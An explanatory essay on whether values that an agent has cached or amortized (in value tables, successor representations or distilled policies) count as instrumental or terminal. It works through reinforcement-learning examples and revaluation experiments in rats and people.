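# Cached and Amortized Value: Instrumental or Terminal When the Original End Is No Longer Consulted

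## Means, ends and the test of where a value comes from

Philosophers and decision theorists divide the things an agent values into means, which it values because of what they lead to, and ends, which are outcomes it values for their own sake. Means have instrumental value, and ends have terminal value. Money is the usual example of a means, and happiness of an end.

The division is easy to apply to an agent that reasons from means to end every time it acts. But many agents work out or learn how good something is, store the answer, and later act on it without repeating the work. Computer scientists call the stored answer a cached value. They call the computation amortized when the work is done during training, so that a learned function can later give the answer with little further work. Brains may well do something similar. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations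 can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, describe a widespread belief among researchers that the brain saves effort when it makes a choice, partly by relying on values it computed beforehand.

Suppose an agent heads for a certain room whenever it can, a preference it learned when the room led to food. It now stores only a high number for the room, and nothing in it represents food or how to get from the room to the food. Does it value the room as a means or as an end? The number would never have become high without the food, which suggests a means. But if someone removed the food, the agent would keep heading for the room, at least until new experience changed the number. An agent that simply liked the room would do the same, which suggests an end.

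### Reward and value

Most of the precise work on this puzzle borrows its terms from reinforcement learning, a family of methods for making a series of decisions well. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard definitions. A state is the situation the agent is in, and an action is something it can do there, which takes it (for certain or with some probability) to another state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The reward function is the rule that says how good each outcome is in itself, as a number. Because rewards arrive at different times, the agent multiplies each one by a discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, once for every step it has to wait. The sum is the return:

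return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount of 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies fifteen steps away counts for 0.86, and the same reward seventeen steps away counts for 0.84, so the agent has a reason to take the quicker route. With a discount of 0, only the immediate reward counts. A value function estimates the total discounted future reward to expect from a state or an action.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) maps the older distinction onto reward and value functions. The reward function expresses a person's ends, and the value function expresses the reward the person anticipates. In the paper's example, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, in which case the reward lies in eating them. Or she may dislike the taste and eat them for her health, in which case eating them brings little or no reward of its own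 but has a high value. An observer who sees only her choice can't tell which explanation is right.

In models of this sort, an end is any outcome to which the reward function assigns a non-zero number. This modeling convention makes the question of means and ends exact for an agent whose reward function is written down, but it leaves open what, if anything, serves as the reward function in a rat or a person.

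### Yudkowsky's four-part formalism

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) begins with a man who wants chocolate. The supermarket has some, but to drive there he needs to get into his car, and for that he needs his keys, so he puts them in his pocket. Then he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket, so he takes the keys out and orders a chocolate pizza. He wanted each step for the sake of the next, so once the supermarket has no chocolate he stops wanting all of them together, and has no separate desire for the keys to unlearn.

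To pin down what happens in such a case, Yudkowsky describes a very simple decision-maker with four parts: a list of possible outcomes, a list of possible actions, a utility function that gives each outcome a number, and a conditional probability function that gives, for each action, the probability of each outcome. The decision-maker scores an action by its expected utility,

EU(action) = sum over outcomes of U(outcome) × P(outcome | action)

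and picks the action with the highest score. Suppose a man's sister has pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death utility 0. With penicillin she survives with probability 0.9, without it with probability 0.3, so giving penicillin scores 0.9 and withholding it scores 0.3.

Yudkowsky insists that these scores are of different kinds, even though they are all plain numbers. Outcomes have utility and actions have expected utility, and substituting one for the other is what programmers call a type error. In this scheme penicillin has no utility, only an expected utility of 0.9, which depends on a belief about what the drug does. If the brother came to think that penicillin causes pneumonia, the 0.9 would fall while the utility function stayed the same.

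An agent can value something terminally and still, on balance, choose against it. If the sister's recovery would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, her brother would withhold the drug. He would still value her life for itself, but the loss of the Earth would outweigh it. So the phrase "whatever it leads to" in the definition of terminal value is a claim about where a thing's value comes from.

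In the bare formalism, instrumental values disappear because actions lead straight to outcomes. They reappear once the decision-maker represents the steps in between. If state B tends to lead to C however one reaches B, a planner who wants C can look for a way to reach B. For Yudkowsky, instrumental value is only a computational shortcut, which works as long as that regularity holds. Being in the car leads to the supermarket, but not if one got in by tearing off the door with a steam shovel. In cases like that, he writes, "you sometimes have to toss away the cached value" and calculate the expected utility itself.

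That advice assumes that the agent can still do the calculation. The shopper can, because he remembers that the trip was for chocolate. The agent in the puzzle has only its number for the room, so without that number it would have nothing to calculate from. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay described people as somewhere in between. In the commenter's view, the brain does the calculation once, stores the result as a "quasi-terminal value", and recalculates it only occasionally. Yudkowsky allows that people probably don't store the full history of how their values arose, and have to reconstruct it by considering hypothetical cases ("would I still want this if…?").

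*Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, defines a terminal preference as one "derived locally rather than by looking at further or distant consequences". Someone who enjoys chocolate, for example, doesn't get that preference by predicting what eating it will lead to. Instrumental value is nonlocal, meaning that it depends on an event's real or expected future. Adding up the instrumental values of many events can therefore count the same good twice.

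The phrase "derived locally" doesn't specify a time. When the agent in the puzzle looks up its number for the room, it considers nothing beyond the room, so the preference is local at that moment. But food played a part when the agent first acquired the number, so the preference was not local then. Under the Arbital definition, the room is an end if we consider the time of lookup and a means if we consider the time of acquisition. The second is also the more natural reading of Yudkowsky, who treats a cached value as an instrumental value in a convenient form.

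### The runtime test

One way to remove the ambiguity is to count a value as instrumental only if the agent computes it from a represented end at the moment it acts. "Runtime test" is a descriptive label for this rule, not an established name, and comes from the programming term for the period when a program is running. Yudkowsky comes close to the rule by placing instrumental value inside the computation of plans. The Arbital entry also comes close by making terminal value depend on how the agent derives a preference, but neither text states the rule as a criterion.

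The rule gives a necessary condition for a value to be instrumental. If the agent in the puzzle doesn't compute the room's value from any end, the rule implies that the value isn't instrumental. To conclude that the value is terminal, one also needs the premise that every value is one or the other. Someone could accept the rule and reject that premise, perhaps by allowing something like the reader's "quasi-terminal" values.

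The rule also combines two requirements. When the agent acts, it must read a representation of the end (the participation clause) and work out the link from means to end (the derivation clause). An agent can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. For example, a commuter who worked out the best way to the office years ago now follows it from memory, but still checks each morning whether the office is open before she leaves. She consults the end but doesn't derive the link. If she forgets to check on a public holiday and travels to a closed office, she has done neither.

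Psychologists use a similar two-part standard, but for actions rather than values. In *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice*, an action counts as goal-directed only if the agent knows what the action will bring about in the present situation and selects it using an internal representation of the desired outcome. The first requirement resembles the derivation clause and the second the participation clause. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, credits Heyes and Dickinson with stressing the role of desire in such action. *Hierarchical Action Control* gives a version that an experimenter can check from outside. It treats an action as goal-directed if the action responds both to a change in its causal relation to its consequences and to a change in the value of those consequences.

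The derivation clause is stricter than a demand for knowledge. An agent can know that a lever brings food simply because it has stored that fact, and if it only looks the fact up, it hasn't worked anything out. How much stricter the clause is depends on what counts as working something out.

### Two routes

An agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to a room with a key, then to food worth 10. The right path leads to a room with a lamp, then to water worth 6. The fork and the two rooms have a reward of 0, and the discount is 0.9 per step.

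Let the agent be a planner, meaning one that computes the value of its options from a model of the world and a reward function each time it chooses. Murphy calls this decision-time planning. The agent uses its model to search over possible futures, scores each of them, takes the first action of the best one, and then does the same again from wherever it ends up. At the fork there are two futures to score:

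left: 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.9² × 10 = 8.1

right: 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.9² × 6 = 4.86

So it goes left. The food is one step from the key room, so that room's value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The lamp room's value is 5.4 by the same reasoning.

In a reward revaluation, an experimenter changes how good an outcome is but not the routes to it. For example, the food might spoil, so that its reward drops to 0. In a transition revaluation, the experimenter changes which actions or states lead to an outcome but not how good it is. For example, the key room might now open onto the water and the lamp room onto the food.

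| Situation | Left | Right | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food 10, water 6 | 8.1 | 4.86 | left |
| Food drops to 0 | 0 | 4.86 | right |
| Food 10, water 6, the rooms' exits swapped | 4.86 | 8.1 | right |

In both cases the planner turns right the next time it stands at the fork. It has to learn only the local fact that changed (the food has spoiled, or this door now leads there) and doesn't need to practise the route again. Russek and colleagues stress that this is a difference in kind, not in speed of learning. An agent that plans from a model can choose correctly on the first attempt after such a change, whereas one that relies on cached values must in general first travel from the starting point to the place that changed.

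Under the runtime test, the key room is clearly a means for the planner and the food is an end. When the planner scores "left", it reads the food's 10 from the reward function, which meets the participation clause. It also combines two single steps, fork to key room and key room to food, which meets the derivation clause. The key room's own reward is 0, so all of its value of 9 comes from the food. The food counts as an end because the planner reads its 10 without deriving it from anything.

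This verdict holds even though the planner stores the reward function and its model, which for Russek and colleagues consists of one-step predictions about where each action leads. The planner doesn't store the result of combining the two. The derivation clause has to mean that the agent combines them on the spot, because otherwise even a planner would fail it.

The planner can also handle things that are partly means and partly ends. Suppose the agent also likes the key room for itself, with a reward of 2. Going left is then worth 0.9 × 2 + 8.1 = 9.9. The calculation keeps the terminal 1.8 separate from the instrumental 8.1, so if the food spoils, left is worth 1.8 and the agent turns right. An agent that had stored only the total of 9.9 for going left could not tell how much of it to subtract.

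### What storing the answer does to the test

Planning this thoroughly takes a lot of computation. Murphy gives the computation needed to search every possible future as (states × actions)^steps. With three states and two actions, that is 36 for two steps and about 60 million for ten. Practical planners therefore search a limited number of steps ahead and score the last state they reach with a value function learned beforehand.

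A second reader of Yudkowsky's essay built an objection on this point. A chess program looks some moves ahead and then roughly evaluates the positions it reaches, which are "terminal" only in the sense that the program stopped calculating there. Life goes on after every outcome people care about, so perhaps all human values are instrumental, and a "terminal" value is just one where someone stopped working out the consequences. Another reader replied that only wins, losses and draws have terminal value for a chess-playing agent, whatever shortcuts the program takes for lack of time. This seems right about chess, where the rules define winning, but it helps less with an agent that has no such rules and whose stored evaluations are all we can examine.

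In the two-route example, a small change is enough to remove the food from the calculation. If the planner looks one step ahead instead of two and uses a stored value of 9 for the key room, it still computes 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 for going left and makes the same choice. If the food then spoils, the stored value stays the same until further learning changes it, so the agent keeps going left.

Agents can store the planner's work in three main forms. With any of them, an agent can go left as the planner does, as long as the food is still worth 10 and the doors have not moved. The simplest form is a value function, which holds a number for how good each state or action is. The agent in the original puzzle stores the number 9 for the key room and needs no record of food. A successor representation predicts how often the agent will visit each state in future, and stores this separately from how good those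 states are. An agent that uses one still reads the food's worth when it chooses but no longer works out the way there, much like the commuter on an ordinary morning. A distilled policy maps situations to actions and is trained to copy the choices of a slower process, so at the fork it may hold only "go left". The game-playing program AlphaZero contains such a policy, because its developers trained its neural network partly to reproduce the moves that a long search favoured.

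## Value functions: storing how good a state is

An agent with a model of its environment could fill a table of values by planning through every route once. Without a model, it has to learn the values from its own trips, usually by temporal-difference learning (TD learning), which adjusts one stored value a little each time the agent moves from one state to the next.

### One step of learning

An update needs the state the agent has just left (s), the reward it received there (r) and the state it has now reached (s′). Before the move, the agent had a stored value V(s) for the old state. Now it can make a better-informed estimate, r + γV(s′), which is the reward it received plus the discounted stored value of the new state. The gap between the two estimates is the prediction error:

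error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The agent moves the old value part of the way toward the new estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × error

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far each update moves V(s). In the basic method, the agent then discards everything about the step except the new V(s).

State values don't tell an agent what to do. To choose a path with them, it must also know which room each path leads to, and that is already a small piece of a model. Q-learning avoids the need for one by storing a value for each action in each state, written Q(s, a):

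Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here "max" is the highest stored value among the actions available in the new state. The agent also needs a rule for choosing actions based on these values. Aronowitz (2024) describes a basic one in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, in which the agent usually takes the highest-valued action and otherwise takes a random one, so that it keeps trying the alternatives. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* compares what such an agent learns to a look-up table. The agent represents neither which states follow which nor the reward function.

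### Building one value from another

Take the fork again, with food worth 10 behind the key room on the left and water worth 6 behind the lamp room on the right. Let every stored value start at 0 and let α be 0.5. Each room has only one way on, so one number per room is enough. If the agent keeps taking the left path, its stored values develop like this:

| Trips completed | Food | Key room | Going left at the fork |
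|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.50 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 4.50 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 9.99 | 8.90 | 7.66 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 9.00 | 8.10 |

On the first trip, nothing changes until the agent eats. The reward is 10, the stored value was 0 and nothing follows, so the error is 10 and the agent adds half of it, raising the stored value to 5. On the second trip, the step from the key room to the food produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the key room's value rises to 2.25. The value of going left starts to rise only on the third trip, because the key room's value was still 0 when the agent went left on the second. Trips down the other path bring the value of going right to 4.86 in the same way.

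Computer scientists call this bootstrapping. The agent builds one estimate from another, without waiting to see how the trip ends. On every trip, the update for going left uses only the fork's reward of 0 and the key room's current value. The food's reward of 10 enters only the update for the food itself. The agent therefore never puts together the steps from the fork to the food, in training or afterwards, which complicates the idea that a cached value is the saved result of a calculation.

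Monte Carlo learning, an alternative method, covers the whole route in one update. The agent waits until the trip is over, adds up the discounted rewards it received, and moves the value of going left toward that total, which here is 8.1 every time. Both methods end up storing the same value for going left. Anyone who calls the stored 8.1 instrumental because the agent once derived it from the food must therefore decide whether a chain of separate updates, none of which covers the whole route, counts as a derivation. It seems reasonable to say it does, since the food's reward determines the final value either way. But then "derived" describes the history of the whole table rather than anything the agent did at one time.

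### The food spoils somewhere else

Suppose an experimenter takes the trained agent to a separate pen and feeds it the same food, now spoiled and worth nothing. Back at the fork, the agent still compares the stored values 8.1 and 4.86 and goes left, while a planner that had visited the pen would go right.

The agent may know about the change. The meal in the pen may well have lowered its stored value for the food to 0. Its table would then hold 0 for the food, 9 for the key room and 8.1 for going left, which can't all be correct, because a room whose only exit leads to worthless food is worth nothing. But the agent updates a value only when it acts from the corresponding state, so it has to walk the route again, usually several times, before the new 0 affects its choice at the fork. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems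 for behavioral control*, describe cached values as "divorced from the outcomes themselves". They add that even when the agent knows an outcome has changed, these values do not change until it again experiences the action producing that outcome.

The agent's choice fails both clauses of the runtime test. It fails the participation clause because the agent reads two numbers at the fork and neither represents food. The table may have an entry for the food, but the agent doesn't use it to choose. The choice fails the derivation clause because picking the larger of two stored numbers doesn't combine any steps. A transition revaluation shows the derivation failure on its own. If the food keeps its worth but the two rooms' exits are swapped, the agent still goes left and now arrives at the water.

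One exception matters for anyone who uses such changes as a test: a stored value can respond at once to a change that is part of the agent's state. If the state includes how hungry the agent is, Q-learning can store a high value for going left when hungry and a low one for going left when full. A large meal will then change the agent's choice immediately, without planning, provided the agent has made the trip in both conditions before. Aronowitz stresses that an agent's states are one of many ways to divide up the world, and that two agents can divide the same situation differently. Whether cached values respond at once to a change therefore depends on how the agent divides up the world. They don't if its states leave the change out or its training never covered it.

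### What one number leaves out

In the two-route example, the value of going left adds up three rewards:

8.1 = r₀ + 0.9r₁ + 0.81r₂

Food worth 10 two steps away satisfies this equation. An immediate reward of 8.1 with nothing after it also does, in which case the agent would be going left for its own sake. A mixture works too, such as 2.7 now, 3 at the next step and 3.33 at the one after. The discounted sum is 8.1 in every case, so the number alone isn't enough to tell whether going left was a means, an end or partly both.

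Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove a related result about explaining an agent's choices. They wanted to recover the future events that had led a trained agent to prefer an action. In their counterexample, an agent starts at a state with two exits. Behind each exit it has one more choice, which gives a reward of either 2 or 1. Both exits have a value of 2 if the agent then picks the larger reward, so the starting state's value is also 2, and that number doesn't show which exit the agent expects to take. They conclude that when several policies are optimal, no method can reliably recover the expected future from the values after training.

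Their remedy is for the agent to keep, during training, a discounted count of the states it expects to visit after each action, alongside that action's value. It updates the counts by the same kind of rule as the values. If both tables start at zero, multiplying the counts by the rewards gives exactly the stored values, though this is not guaranteed with neural networks. In blackjack, Yau and colleagues trained one agent on a small, fixed set of past experience, and it stopped taking cards too early. The counts showed that it overestimated its chance of going bust, which could not have been learned from its low value for taking a card. Other designers split the value itself. For example, *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) stores expected future events separately from the weights on them.

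An inspector who can see the whole table and also has a map can recover some of what is lost. A state's reward is its stored value minus the discounted value of the next state. For the trained agent, this gives 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0 at the fork, 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 in the key room and 10 for the food, so the inspector can correctly identify the food as the only end on the left path. The agent can't do this calculation because it has no map.

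Even for the inspector, the method works only if the values have settled. After three trips, the same subtraction gives 1.01 − 0.9 × 4.5, or about −3, as if there were a punishment at the fork, which there isn't. After the meal in the pen, the food's value is 0 but the key room's is still 9, so the subtraction gives the key room a reward of 9, as if the agent had liked the room for itself all along. This error is worse because it misclassifies the room in the same situation that made the question of means and ends hard.

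### Inspecting a trained critic

Large systems usually replace the table with a neural network, called a critic, that estimates the value of each state it receives. The critic still outputs only one number per state, so a high output doesn't prove that the system wants the thing in front of it or that it wants something further on.

Researchers can learn more about a value function by changing its input and seeing how its output changes. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, did this with an agent trained on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as making a pickaxe or collecting a diamond, and gains or loses 0.1 as its health rises or falls. The researchers froze the critic, edited single features of a scene and compared the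 resulting values.

The agent can collect a diamond only with an iron pickaxe. In 95.6% of the scenes tested, the critic assigned a higher value to the scene with both the diamond and the pickaxe than to versions that lacked one or both. In 99.3% of cases, it assigned a higher value to a ripe plant than to an unripe one, which the agent can't usefully eat. In 82.3% of cases, nearby water raised the value most when the agent was low on both health and water. This last result is an example of the exception above, because the agent's thirst is part of the state, so a stored value can vary with it.

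These patterns are good evidence that the critic's value for a visible diamond depends on whether the agent can get it. If the critic had only learned to value the sight of diamonds, its value would not depend on whether the agent had the pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues also conclude that the critic contains an implicit model of the world, but this is less certain, because a network that had only learned different values for different combinations of features would pass the same tests.

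The edits change whether the diamond is there and whether the agent can mine it, but not the reward for a diamond. If the designers stopped rewarding diamonds, the frozen critic would output the same values as before. Its values can track the conditions for reaching an end in fine detail without the network consulting that end.

Crafter's reward function also mixes means and ends. Making a pickaxe earns a one-time reward and opens the way to later rewards. Naderi and colleagues found that adding tools and materials to an empty inventory generally lowered the critic's value, and that swapping in a late-game inventory lowered it for both the early and the late scene in 89.1% of pairs. The value more likely fell because a full inventory indicates that the agent has already collected most of the available reward than because the agent disliked tools.

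### Why store values at all

The computation needed for a full search rises steeply with each extra step. With a table, the agent at the fork reads two numbers, however far away the food is. *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (Carvalho, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar tradeoff, in which an agent can retrieve a cached prediction with little extra computation but may need new experience when its task changes.

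Daw and colleagues add that stored values take less computation to use and are sometimes also more accurate. They model the brain as having two controllers, one that searches a tree of possible futures and one that relies on cached values.

The search controller may be wrong about the tree, and each further step of its calculation adds some noise. The caching controller calculates almost nothing, so it adds almost no noise, but it makes poor use of experience. As in the table of trips above, information about the food reaches the earlier states only one step at a time. The world may also change, which gradually makes old experience less relevant, and this hurts the caching controller more because it learns more slowly.

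Daw and colleagues therefore have each controller estimate how uncertain it is as well as how good each action is. The measure is the variance of its estimate, meaning how widely the plausible values spread. Randomness in the world doesn't count as uncertainty here. A controller that knows a lever pays out exactly half the time is certain of the lever's value. For each action, the agent then follows a simple rule:

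- if the search estimate has the smaller variance, use the search estimate;
- otherwise, use the cached value.

Daw and colleagues simulated a rat that presses a lever and then goes to a food tray for a pellet. Early in training, search was the more certain controller for both actions. With more training, caching took over the lever press, which is further from the food and needs an extra step of search, while search kept control of the visit to the tray. When the simulated rat had two actions that led to two different foods, it had less experience with each, and search kept control of the lever press too. The simulated rat responded to devaluation only when search controlled the action, which matches the broad pattern in the experiments on real rats that the model was built to explain. They did not try to fit the exact response rates.

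The rule compares only how certain the two estimates are. Suppose the search controller takes the spoiled food into account and assigns going left a value of 0 with a variance of 0.5, while the cached value is 8.1 with a variance of 0.3 (both variances are invented for illustration). The agent goes left because the cached value has the lower variance, even though the search controller's estimate is that going left is worth nothing.

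This possibility exposes a gap in the participation clause. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, both controllers in the model finish their estimates before the agent compares them. So the agent reads a representation of the food's worth when it acts, but acts on a number that doesn't depend on that representation. This satisfies the participation clause, taken literally. To give the verdict its supporters would presumably want, the clause has to require that the reading help determine the value the agent acts on.

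The same detail means that the rule, as modeled, saves no effort, because the agent has already done the search by the time it falls back on the cached value. The model explains why an agent might trust stored values, but any time saved has to come from some other arrangement. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* lists the choice between the two controllers among the areas where much more work is needed. Later models measure trust differently. For example, *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity* gives more control to whichever strategy has made the more reliable predictions so far.

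Daw and colleagues would probably deny that a value stops being instrumental when the caching controller takes over. In their account, both controllers pursue "identical rational ends", and caching is sometimes the better way to reach them. Aronowitz likewise uses "instrumental" for the expected value of actions and "intrinsic" for the reward of outcomes, without requiring a fresh calculation. Both usages classify a value by what it estimates or what it is for, whereas the runtime test classifies it by what the agent consults. By that test, the lever press changes status partway through training, even though the lever, the pellet and the rat's liking for pellets stay the same.

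### Search that ends in a stored value

A planner that cuts its search short and scores the last state with a stored value relies on both methods. With n steps of search, the value of a route is

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ)

The agent calculates every term except the last, which it looks up. Daw and colleagues suggest that a brain could work this way too. At each point in the tree, it could weigh the time or calories that further search would take against the expected gain in accuracy, and use the cached value when more search isn't worthwhile. This would save effort because the brain decides before searching further, rather than comparing the two controllers after both have finished.

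At the fork, an agent that looks one step ahead works out which room each path leads to and reads that room's stored value. This agent responds to some changes but not others. In the table below, each agent has learned the local fact that changed but has not walked the route again. The correct choice is now "right" in every row.

| Change | Full planner | One step of search, then stored values | Stored action values only |
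|---|---|---|---|
| The food spoils | right | left | left |
| The rooms' exits change places | right | left | left |
| The two paths at the fork change places | right | right | left |

In the last row, the one-step searcher finds that the left path now leads to the lamp room, so it scores left at 0.9 × 5.4 = 4.86 and right at 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. It detects this change because the change is within its one step of search. The other two changes are beyond that step, where it uses its old numbers.

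This agent fits the runtime test awkwardly. It derives the left path's value by working out that the path leads to the key room and discounting accordingly. But it never reads the worth of any end, because the key room has a reward of 0 and its value of 9 is a stored estimate. The agent uses that 9 without deriving it from anything, just as the full planner uses the food's number.

On a strict reading of the test, going left has no instrumental value for this agent, because its calculation stops short of the food. On the same reading, a chess program that looks ten moves ahead values its moves instrumentally near the end of the game, where its search can reach checkmate, but not in the opening, where its search ends in stored evaluations, even though the program hasn't changed. On a looser reading, instrumental value would come in degrees, depending on how much of the route the agent calculates,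 and the degree would vary with circumstances. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* proposes a model in which the planner expands the parts of the tree where further thought is most likely to help, uses cached values for the rest, and adjusts how far it searches to the time and mental resources available. Such an agent might calculate its way to the food when it has time and rely on the key room's stored 9 when it has to hurry.

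## Successor representations: storing where a state leads

Each number in a value table combines how soon and how often the agent will reach a place with how good it is to be there. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed a way to learn the first part separately. For each state, the agent stores a row of predictions about how often it will visit every state from then on, and these rows make up the successor representation. To help agents generalize, Dayan argued that states that lead to similar places should have similar representations. Separating the two parts also lets an agent look up where a path leads independently of what that place is worth.

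### The successor matrix

Each entry M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′ for an agent that starts in s, with each visit discounted by γ once for every step before it happens:

M(s, s′) = expected value of [1(s₀ = s′) + γ·1(s₁ = s′) + γ²·1(s₂ = s′) + …]

Here 1(…) equals 1 if the agent is in s′ at that step and 0 otherwise. To get a value, the agent multiplies each entry by the reward of the state it refers to and adds up the results:

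V(s) = sum over s′ of M(s, s′) × R(s′)

*Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (Geerts, Stachenfeld and Burgess, 2019) counts the agent's current state as a visit, and the examples below do the same. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) starts counting from the next state, which changes the numbers but not the agent's choices.

To choose between actions, the agent needs one row for each. At the fork, with a discount of 0.9, the two rows are:

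| | Fork | Key room | Lamp room | Food | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going left | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Going right | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 6 |

Going left is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and going right is worth 0.81 × 6 = 4.86, the same values the planner computes. But the agent's calculation also shows that all of the 8.1 comes from the food, which a stored 8.1 could not. The row entries are the same discounted counts that Yau and colleagues stored to explain an agent's choices, except that here the agent uses them to choose.

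A row includes entries for both the key room and the food, but it doesn't show that one lies on the way to the other. An entry of 0.81 could mean certain arrival after two steps or a 90% chance of arriving after one.

### Learning the matrix

The agent can learn M with nearly the same update as a value function. After each step, it adjusts the whole row for the state it has just left:

M(s, s′) ← M(s, s′) + α × [1(s = s′) + γM(next state, s′) − M(s, s′)]

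The only change is that a visit replaces a reward, so each step produces one prediction error for every state in the row. Vértes and Sahani (2019) point out in *A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments* that these errors concern which states come next, not reward. The agent learns the rewards separately.

Every entry starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5, as before. After three trips down the left path, the entry for food is 0.875 in the food's own row, 0.45 in the key room's row and 0.101 in the row for going left. Multiplied by 10, these entries match the value learner's numbers after three trips. The prediction of food spreads back one step per trip, just as its value did.

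The value learner's 8.1 depends on the food having been worth 10 during training, but an agent that wandered down the left path often enough would learn the 0.81 even if the food had been worthless. So the stored link from going left to food need not come from any end, and it becomes a link from means to end only when the agent multiplies it by a reward.

An agent that already had a one-step model could calculate the matrix directly:

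M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹

T holds the probability of moving from each state to each other state in one step, and the identity matrix I counts the starting state. Vértes and Sahani describe the result as a precompiled model.

### Why the matrix depends on the policy

The probabilities in T reflect the agent's own choices as well as the layout of the world. Suppose the lamp room has a second door, to a closet with a jar of honey. The agent doesn't care for honey, so it always goes from the lamp room to the water. In the row for going right, the entry for the closet is therefore close to 0, even though the closet, like the water, is two steps from the fork.

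Carvalho and colleagues show the size of this effect in a small grid of squares. One square on the shortest path to a goal has an entry of 0.66 for an agent that takes that path, but 0.16 for an agent that moves at random from the same starting square. A square off the shortest path has an entry of 0 for the first agent, however close it is.

Suppose the agent acquires a taste for honey somewhere else, and the reward for honey rises from 0 to 20. A planner would calculate that going right can lead to honey, worth 0.81 × 20 = 16.2, and turn right. The successor agent also uses the new reward of 20, but multiplies it by its stored 0. Its value for going right stays at 4.86, so it goes left. Psychologists call this kind of test "policy revaluation" because the new reward matters only if the agent also changes what it does later on the route.

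### Spoiled food and swapped doors

The two changes from the earlier sections now have different effects. In each case, the agent has learned the local fact that changed but has not walked the route again.

| Change | True values (left, right) | Agent's values (left, right) | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1, 4.86 | 8.1, 4.86 | left |
| The food spoils | 0, 4.86 | 0, 4.86 | right |
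| The rooms' exits change places | 4.86, 8.1 | 8.1, 4.86 | left |

When the food's reward falls to 0, the value of going left immediately falls from 8.1 to 0. The agent doesn't need to learn the new reward fully. If it updates rewards with a learning rate of 0.5, one meal of spoiled food in a separate pen lowers the stored reward from 10 to 5. Going left is then worth 4.05, which is already less than 4.86. The agent must, however, recognize the food in the pen as the food behind the key room.

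The swapped doors have no such effect. An agent that starts in the key room and comes out at the water updates the key room's row, but the row for going left still has 0.81 under food. At the fork it computes 8.1 for going left and 4.86 for going right, so it goes left and arrives at the water.

*Temporally Extended Successor Representations* (Sargent, Barry and colleagues, 2022) compared how quickly successor agents and Q-learning agents adapted to a moved reward in three simulated grids. The agents trained for 10,000 episodes before the reward moved. The successor agents then changed their policies sharply within a few episodes, while the Q-learners kept adjusting theirs for much longer. But an agent still has to find the new reward, and its old policy keeps taking it to the old location. In the hardest grid, the basic successor agent had not, on average, found the best route after 10,000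 episodes.

### Two answers from one test

At the fork, the successor agent reads that food is worth 10 and multiplies this by a stored 0.81 to get the 8.1 on which it acts. This satisfies the participation clause, including the stricter version, which requires the reading to affect the choice. It doesn't satisfy the derivation clause, because the agent looks up the 0.81 and never combines the step from the fork to the key room with the step from there to the food.

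The agent multiplies 0.81 by 10 to work out how much the food adds to the total. But the derivation clause is about the link between going left and getting food, which the agent retrieves from storage rather than working out.

The two halves of the runtime test therefore give opposite results for the same choice. If both halves are required, going left has no instrumental value for this agent, which is hard to accept because the agent goes left only as long as the food is worth having. If participation is enough, going left is plainly a means.

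Yudkowsky's shopper example gives some reason to keep the derivation clause. The shopper took the keys out of his pocket when he heard about the earthquake, though he liked chocolate as much as ever. A successor agent with a stored link from keys to chocolate would have kept them there unless it had stopped liking chocolate. The shopper's attitude to his keys depends on both his end and his beliefs about whether the keys will help him reach it, while the successor agent's attitude responds immediately only to changes in its end.

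### Three tests on people

Carvalho and colleagues point out that experimenters can't distinguish a planner from an agent that uses successor representations by making an outcome worse, since both would stop pursuing it. To distinguish them, experimenters have to change the route to the outcome.

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, made both kinds of change. Participants first learned that state 1 led to state 3 and then to state 5, which paid $10, and that state 2 led to state 4 and then to state 6, which paid $1. In a second phase, they saw only the later parts of these sequences. For half of the participants, the experimenters swapped the payments, so state 5 paid $1 and state 6 paid $10. For the other half, they kept the payments the same but swapped the transitions, so state 3 led to state 6 and state 4 led to state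 5. Finally, everyone chose between states 1 and 2, which had not appeared in the second phase. State 2 was now the right choice for both groups.

A planner would choose state 2 in both groups, and an agent with only cached values would stay with state 1 in both. A mixture of the two would do equally well in both groups, whatever the proportions. A successor agent would switch to state 2 when state 5 lost its $10 but not when state 3 stopped leading there, because its row for state 1 predicts state 5.

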